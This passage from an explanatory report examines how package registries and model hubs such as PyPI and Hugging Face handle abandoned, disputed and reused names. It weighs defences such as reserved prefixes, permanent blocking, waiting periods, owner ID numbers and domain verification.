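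An attacker can still buy a similar domain for a few dollars, and many Maven namespaces have outlasted the domains they were based on. Lev's early draft of *PEP 752* (2024), a proposal for PyPI, rejected domain checks because most software projects have no domain and the checks would favour organizations that can afford one.

Maven Central partly avoids this problem by accepting a GitHub account instead of a domain, which gives the publisher a namespace such as io.github.username. The publisher doesn't have to pay for a domain, but the namespace depends on a GitHub name, which can also change hands.

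### Scopes and names without an owner

On npm, AIOrg's account would come with the scope @aiorg, which works much like a namespace on a model hub. But npm also allows names without a scope, so @aiorg/translator and aiorg-translator can belong to different people. In *PEP 752*, Lev and Potiuk (2024) rejected scopes for PyPI partly because users would confuse such pairs.

They also pointed out that companies change their names, and that each change would in effect rename every package in the company's scope. Model hubs already have this problem and handle it with redirects, which a stranger may later be able to override.

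Docker Hub hosts container images, which package a program with the software it needs. Docker controls the names that have no owner prefix and reviews the "official images" published under them. Other publishers put an owner name before the image name, and companies that Docker has vetted can get a "Verified Publisher" badge. Ollama similarly controls names without a prefix, such as qwen3.

If Alibaba closed its accounts, no stranger could take over qwen3 on Ollama, because the name never belonged to Alibaba. But the platform has to decide which projects deserve a short name, and small developers are unlikely to get one.

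### How PyPI handles abandoned and disputed names

PyPI's rules on disputes come from PEP 541. (A PEP, or Python Enhancement Proposal, is a document that proposes a change to Python or to the way its community works.) According to PyPI's *Name Retention*, a project is abandoned only if it meets all of these conditions:

- PyPI's maintainers can't reach the owner, after trying at least three times over as long as six weeks.
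- The project has had no release in the past 12 months.
- The owner hasn't been active on the project's home page, if it has one.

Someone who wants to continue an abandoned project must have tried to contact the owner and improved their own copy of the software. They must also explain why they can't use a different name. The rules are stricter for someone who wants the name for another project. That project must already exist and be notable, and download figures must show that nobody uses the abandoned one.

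When Python's developers discussed this policy, Rose (2017), in *RFC 2*, worried that programs would suddenly install a different project under a familiar name. Langa (2017), who wrote the policy, replied in *RFC 2* that the condition on downloads was there to prevent this. But automatic copying gives even unused packages some downloads. Barker (2017), in *Outstanding questions for PEP 541*, suggested publishing a few dummy packages to measure how many an unused package gets.

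PyPI does not judge disputes between active projects. If somebody registers a name that a developer already uses elsewhere, the developer can't claim it, even if their project is famous and the one on PyPI is obscure. Under this rule, the company Jina AI couldn't have taken the name "jina-ai" from an active holder just by being better known.

If the project was empty, the company could have complained that the owner was squatting on the name. It could also have made a trademark claim. Lawyers for the Python Software Foundation, the non-profit that runs PyPI, consider these claims. The foundation can then remove the project or give it to someone else, and PyPI may act before the owner has replied.

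The policy bars reassigning a name against the wishes of an owner who can be reached, with an exception for trademarks. This protection is also limited because the working group with the final say can reassign a project even when a case doesn't meet every requirement.

These rules also don't apply after an owner deletes a project. Anyone can then register the name immediately, even if thousands of programs still request it.

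### Reserved prefixes on PyPI

PEP 752 would let an organization reserve the start of a package name. If Google reserved "google-cloud", PyPI would reject anyone else's new package if its name began with "google-cloud-". Owners of existing packages could keep the names and continue to publish updates. The idea comes from NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET software.

They wanted to stop attackers from taking the names of packages that people expect but that don't exist yet. For example, users of a new product may expect the monitoring company Datadog to support it, and an attacker could publish a package with the likely name before Datadog does. Mir2k prepared much the same trick on Hugging Face by creating empty repositories named after expected models.

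The developers of Apache Airflow, a program for scheduling computing tasks, discuss the names of new packages in public, and somebody registered apache-airflow-providers-edge before they could. The holder had published nothing, so the developers couldn't see who it was. They had to ask PyPI for the name under PEP 541, according to a participant in the forum discussion of *PEP 752*.

Python Enhancement Proposals' *Packaging PEPs* now lists PEP 752 as accepted but possibly not yet implemented. *PyCon US 2026 Packaging Summit Recap* (Bernát, 2026) doesn't include it among the decisions made up to May 2026, so it was accepted after that. Acceptance doesn't guarantee PyPI will introduce the feature soon. An earlier proposal against dependency confusion had provisional approval for three years, but Python's developers rejected it in April 2026 because nobody had met the conditions for final approval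 (Bernát, 2026).

PEP 752 also doesn't decide who deserves a prefix. PyPI's own policy for that, PEP 755, is still under consideration.

### Who would get a prefix?

Under the draft policy in *PEP 755* (Lev, 2024), only organizations may apply to reserve a prefix, and those that pay for their PyPI accounts go to the front of the queue. The prefix can't be a common word such as "tool", and it should have more than three characters and clearly identify its owner. The organization should already use it, and there should be evidence that leaving it unreserved could cause confusion or harm.

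Organizations that don't pay would have to be large open-source projects, universities, government bodies or non-profits. Reviewers would also be more lenient with paying organizations that haven't started using a prefix. Lev argues that the fees would pay for more reviewers, and that paying organizations need less checking because PyPI has already approved them.

One participant in the discussion of *PEP 752* objected that this would put corporations above volunteers and give PyPI's administrators more work. Another doubted that such overloaded administrators could vet applications as carefully as the community wanted. At one point, PyPI reportedly had 9,800 unanswered requests for organization accounts.

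The draft could also hurt volunteers who did nothing wrong. Suppose a volunteer published aiorg-tools years before AIOrg reserved "aiorg". The volunteer could keep the package, but PyPI would put a sign of distrust on its page, perhaps a warning triangle. Packages from the prefix's owner would have no mark. Lev decided against giving them a tick because people might take it as a promise of safety, as customers could have taken the green tick in Google's catalog.

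A reservation can also lapse. If an organization deletes its PyPI account without sharing the prefix, the prefix becomes unclaimed and the marks disappear. The 2024 version of PEP 752 recommended letting any organization claim a released prefix. A revision in August 2025 removed that recommendation, leaving each registry to decide. If PyPI lets a stranger claim AIOrg's old prefix, the stranger could publish new packages that seem to come from AIOrg.

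### Never reissuing a name

The simplest defence against namespace reuse is to block released names permanently. This protects programs that nobody has checked for years, and their owners don't have to do anything. It doesn't stop lookalike names or attackers who steal a genuine account.

Permanent blocking wastes fewer names on a model hub than on PyPI. If a hub retires the owner name AIOrg, other publishers can still call their models Translator_v1, but if a one-level registry like PyPI retires "translator", nobody else can use it. On a hub, blocking mainly hurts people and companies that share a name with a former owner.

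Permanent blocking could also help squatters. Somebody could register the name of a company that hasn't joined the hub, delete the account and leave the company unable to use its own name. A squatter who kept the account could demand more money for it if every other good name was permanently blocked.

A hub could reduce this harm by releasing names under which nobody ever published anything, since programs normally have no reason to request them. There are exceptions, such as "checkpoints", which programs can request because they treat a folder name as a model name. Similarly, people who mistype a command can ask PyPI for a package called requirements.txt, so PyPI has prohibited that name. A hub could also prohibit common folder names.

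Staff would have to decide the remaining cases. They could verify a company's identity and give it the account with its name, but old programs might still request the former owner's models. Blocking those owner/model pairs, as GitHub does for popular repositories, would keep those requests from reaching the company. The company couldn't use the blocked model names, which is a small loss if it never published those models.

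### Reissuing after a waiting period

A waiting period would prevent a quick substitution between two of Google's daily scans, but some programs request old names for much longer. Even a one-year wait wouldn't have protected the IntelliJ IDEA users who saw a package recommended five years after it was deleted.

Redirects make waiting to release a name less useful, because users have no reason to update the old name while it still works. The hub could send a warning with each redirect, or turn redirects off for a few hours at a time before releasing the name. Turning them off would interrupt some programs, but their operators could update the name while the interruptions were still short.

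If an old name stayed reserved until requests for it had almost stopped, an attacker could prolong the wait by sending false requests. This could keep a legitimate newcomer from getting the name, so staff would still need to handle complaints.

A waiting period mostly burdens new publishers. A start-up that needs a released name for a product launch may not be able to wait three months, while a large company may be able to persuade the hub's staff to make an exception.

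### A permanent number for each owner

A hub could let strangers register old names if programs could detect a change of owner. The hub would give each account a number and never reuse it. When a program first downloaded AIOrg/Translator_v1, it would record AIOrg's number in a lock file. If the name later led to an account with a different number, the program would stop and warn the user. SSH, a tool for logging in to servers, similarly stores each server's key and warns the user if the key changes.

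This warning would also appear when one company sold a model to another. The hub could reduce false alarms by giving each repository a permanent number too. The table shows which numbers would change, assuming a repository keeps its number when its owner moves it.

| Event | Owner's number | Repository's number |
|---|---|---|
| AIOrg changes its account name | Same | Same |
| AIOrg moves the model to another organization | Changes | Same |
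| AIOrg deletes the model and creates it again | Same | Changes |
| A stranger takes AIOrg's released name and recreates the model | Changes | Changes |
| An attacker steals AIOrg's account and replaces the files | Same | Same |

Only the stranger's takeover changes both numbers, so a program could stop when both change and show a milder notice when only one does. Somebody who moved a model and later recreated it would still cause a false alarm, but this should be uncommon. The numbers wouldn't help against a stolen account.

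Lev and Potiuk considered asking users to confirm a package's origin the first time they install it. They rejected this because someone who installs a large project could face hundreds of questions, and an automated build has nobody to answer them. Recorded numbers avoid most of this problem because the program interrupts the user only after a change. However, they don't protect a first-time user from a name that has already changed owners.

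The hub would have to add the numbers to its public records, and the developers of Transformers, Ollama and the cloud catalogs would have to check them. Publishers wouldn't have to apply for anything, so small ones would get the same protection as large ones. The rule would mainly hurt operators whose programs stop after a legitimate change.

### Reserving names for known organizations

Hugging Face could reserve the names of well-known organizations before impostors take them, or reserve prefixes as PEP 752 does. If Meta had reserved "facebook" as a prefix, the hub would have rejected the impostor facebook-llama. But reserving "openai" wouldn't have stopped the impostor Open-OSS, and reserving "AIOrg" wouldn't stop AI0rg unless the hub also treated look-alike characters as the same.

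A company has to know that it needs a reservation. Protect AI found impostors using the names of Hyatt and Visa, neither of which is known for publishing models. A hotel chain might not qualify under a rule like the one in PEP 755, because applicants should already be using the name on the registry. A looser rule would protect Hyatt but also let companies claim many names they never use.

Companies already protect names by registering empty packages under them. A participant in the discussion of PEP 752 searched PyPI for a standard description and found 1,272 empty packages that seemed to exist only to keep attackers from using one company's names. This defence technically violates PyPI's policy, which counts empty packages as squatting. A proposal in another forum discussion, *PyPI as a Project repository vs. Name registry*, would let people reserve a name, such as a trademark, if they publicly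 explained why, but it would generally not let companies reserve names for software they keep private.

A public list of reservations would let developers see which names are unavailable, but it could reveal a company's future products. PEP 755 rejected a public list for this reason, while the 2025 revision of PEP 752 required one. One critic argued that PyPI is a public resource and that companies have other ways to keep their plans secret.

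Reservations would also make the hub judge who deserves a name. Different companies can legally hold the same trademark for different goods, and many names are ordinary words. A hub could avoid most of these decisions by reserving only exact names, and only for applicants who prove they control a matching domain. But then it would have to choose between the owners of aiorg.com and aiorg.es. Maven Central avoids this choice because it includes the whole domain in the name.

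If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, the hub would be judging name disputes while owned by a company that publishes its own models there and competes with other publishers, such as AMD. An independent panel could decide appeals, although the hub would have to pay for it. Hugging Face doesn't appear to have announced new rules on who may hold a name since it agreed to the sale in September 2026.

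### Who would bear the delay?

If a hub reviewed every new name, everyone would face delays. Large companies could plan for them or pay for a faster decision, but a student who has just finished a model might have to wait weeks.

By May 2026, developers were creating about 24,000 new packages a month on PyPI, up from 8,000, while PyPI had one full-time safety and security engineer. At five minutes each, reviewing these names would take 2,000 hours a month, or about 12 full-time people. Disputed names would take much longer.

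A hub could review only names that resemble a reserved one and let everyone else publish immediately. Most small publishers would notice no change. Those whose names happen to be similar would still have to wait, so the hub would need a deadline for its decision and a way to appeal.

### Letting programs check the owner

Programs can use the result of a review only if the hub includes it in its public records. PEP 752 has the package registry publish whether a package's owner holds the matching prefix. Hugging Face could add the owner's verified domain to each model's record, with the date of the latest check. A company could then configure its programs to accept AIOrg's models only from an account linked to aiorg.com.

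This would stop many lookalikes, as well as a stranger who took over AIOrg's released account name but didn't control its domain. It wouldn't stop someone who had stolen the genuine account.

A participant in the PEP 752 discussion pointed out a harder problem: the program has to know the right domain in advance. If the hub supplies the expected domain along with the model, an impostor's own domain will always match. Phishing attacks show that people are also bad at spotting false domains, so displaying the domain on a web page may not help much.

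The objection is strongest for someone who downloads a model once from an unfamiliar developer. A company that uses models from the same ten developers for years can have one person look up the developers' domains, and its programs can then check those domains at every download. The company would also need a rule for expired domains, such as rejecting any that the hub hasn't checked in the past month.

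If companies accepted only verified accounts, publishers without a domain would lose customers even though they had done nothing suspicious. The hub could accept other evidence, such as a university email address or a link from an established GitHub account. It could also list the evidence it had checked in a form that programs can read, so that companies didn't have to treat every publisher without a domain as unknown.

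### Hugging Face and the OpenSSF principles

In February 2024, CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, and OpenSSF published voluntary standards for package registries (CISA, 2024). *Principles for Package Repository Security* (Cable and Steindler, 2024) defines four levels, from 0 (very little security) to 3 (advanced security). The principles are for software packages, but most also make sense for models. The table applies those most relevant to names and publishers.

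| Principle | Level | Hugging Face |
|---|---:|---|
| Take steps against typosquatting | 1 | Has namespaces but accepts lookalike owners |
| Offer tokens limited to particular packages | 1 | Yes, fine-grained tokens |
| Let users pin an exact version | 1 | Yes, by commit hash |
| Detect abandoned email domains | 2 | No check apparent |
| Require two-factor login for critical packages | 2 | Offers it, but no such requirement apparent |
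| Stop others from reusing a deleted package's name and version | 2 | Only for users who pin a commit |
| Look for malware | 2 | Yes |
| Offer short-lived upload tokens | 3 | Yes, since June 2026 |
| Support proof of how a package was built | 3 | Records the build service for some uploads |
| Publish a log of events | 3 | No public log of ownership changes apparent |

Hugging Face therefore has some of the most advanced features, such as trusted publishing (level 3), but seems to lack more basic ones, such as the check for abandoned email domains (level 2) that PyPI has run since 2025. That check would be easier to build than trusted publishing was, and publishers wouldn't have to change how they work.

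The principles also do little to protect names. Cable and Steindler count namespaces as a step against typosquatting, so Hugging Face arguably meets that principle even though anyone can register a lookalike owner name. The rule on deleted packages covers only the combination of name and version, so PyPI satisfies it even though the new owner of a deleted package's name can still reach everyone who requests the newest version. A hub could meet every principle in the table and still let a stranger register AIOrg's old name.

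A public log could do more against name reuse than the rule on deleted packages. If Hugging Face recorded each time an account closed or a name changed hands, Google could remove AIOrg's models from its catalog within minutes and find earlier takeovers that its daily scan had missed. But attackers could use the same log to find newly released names. Hugging Face could guard against this by keeping each name out of use for a few weeks after its release appeared in the log.
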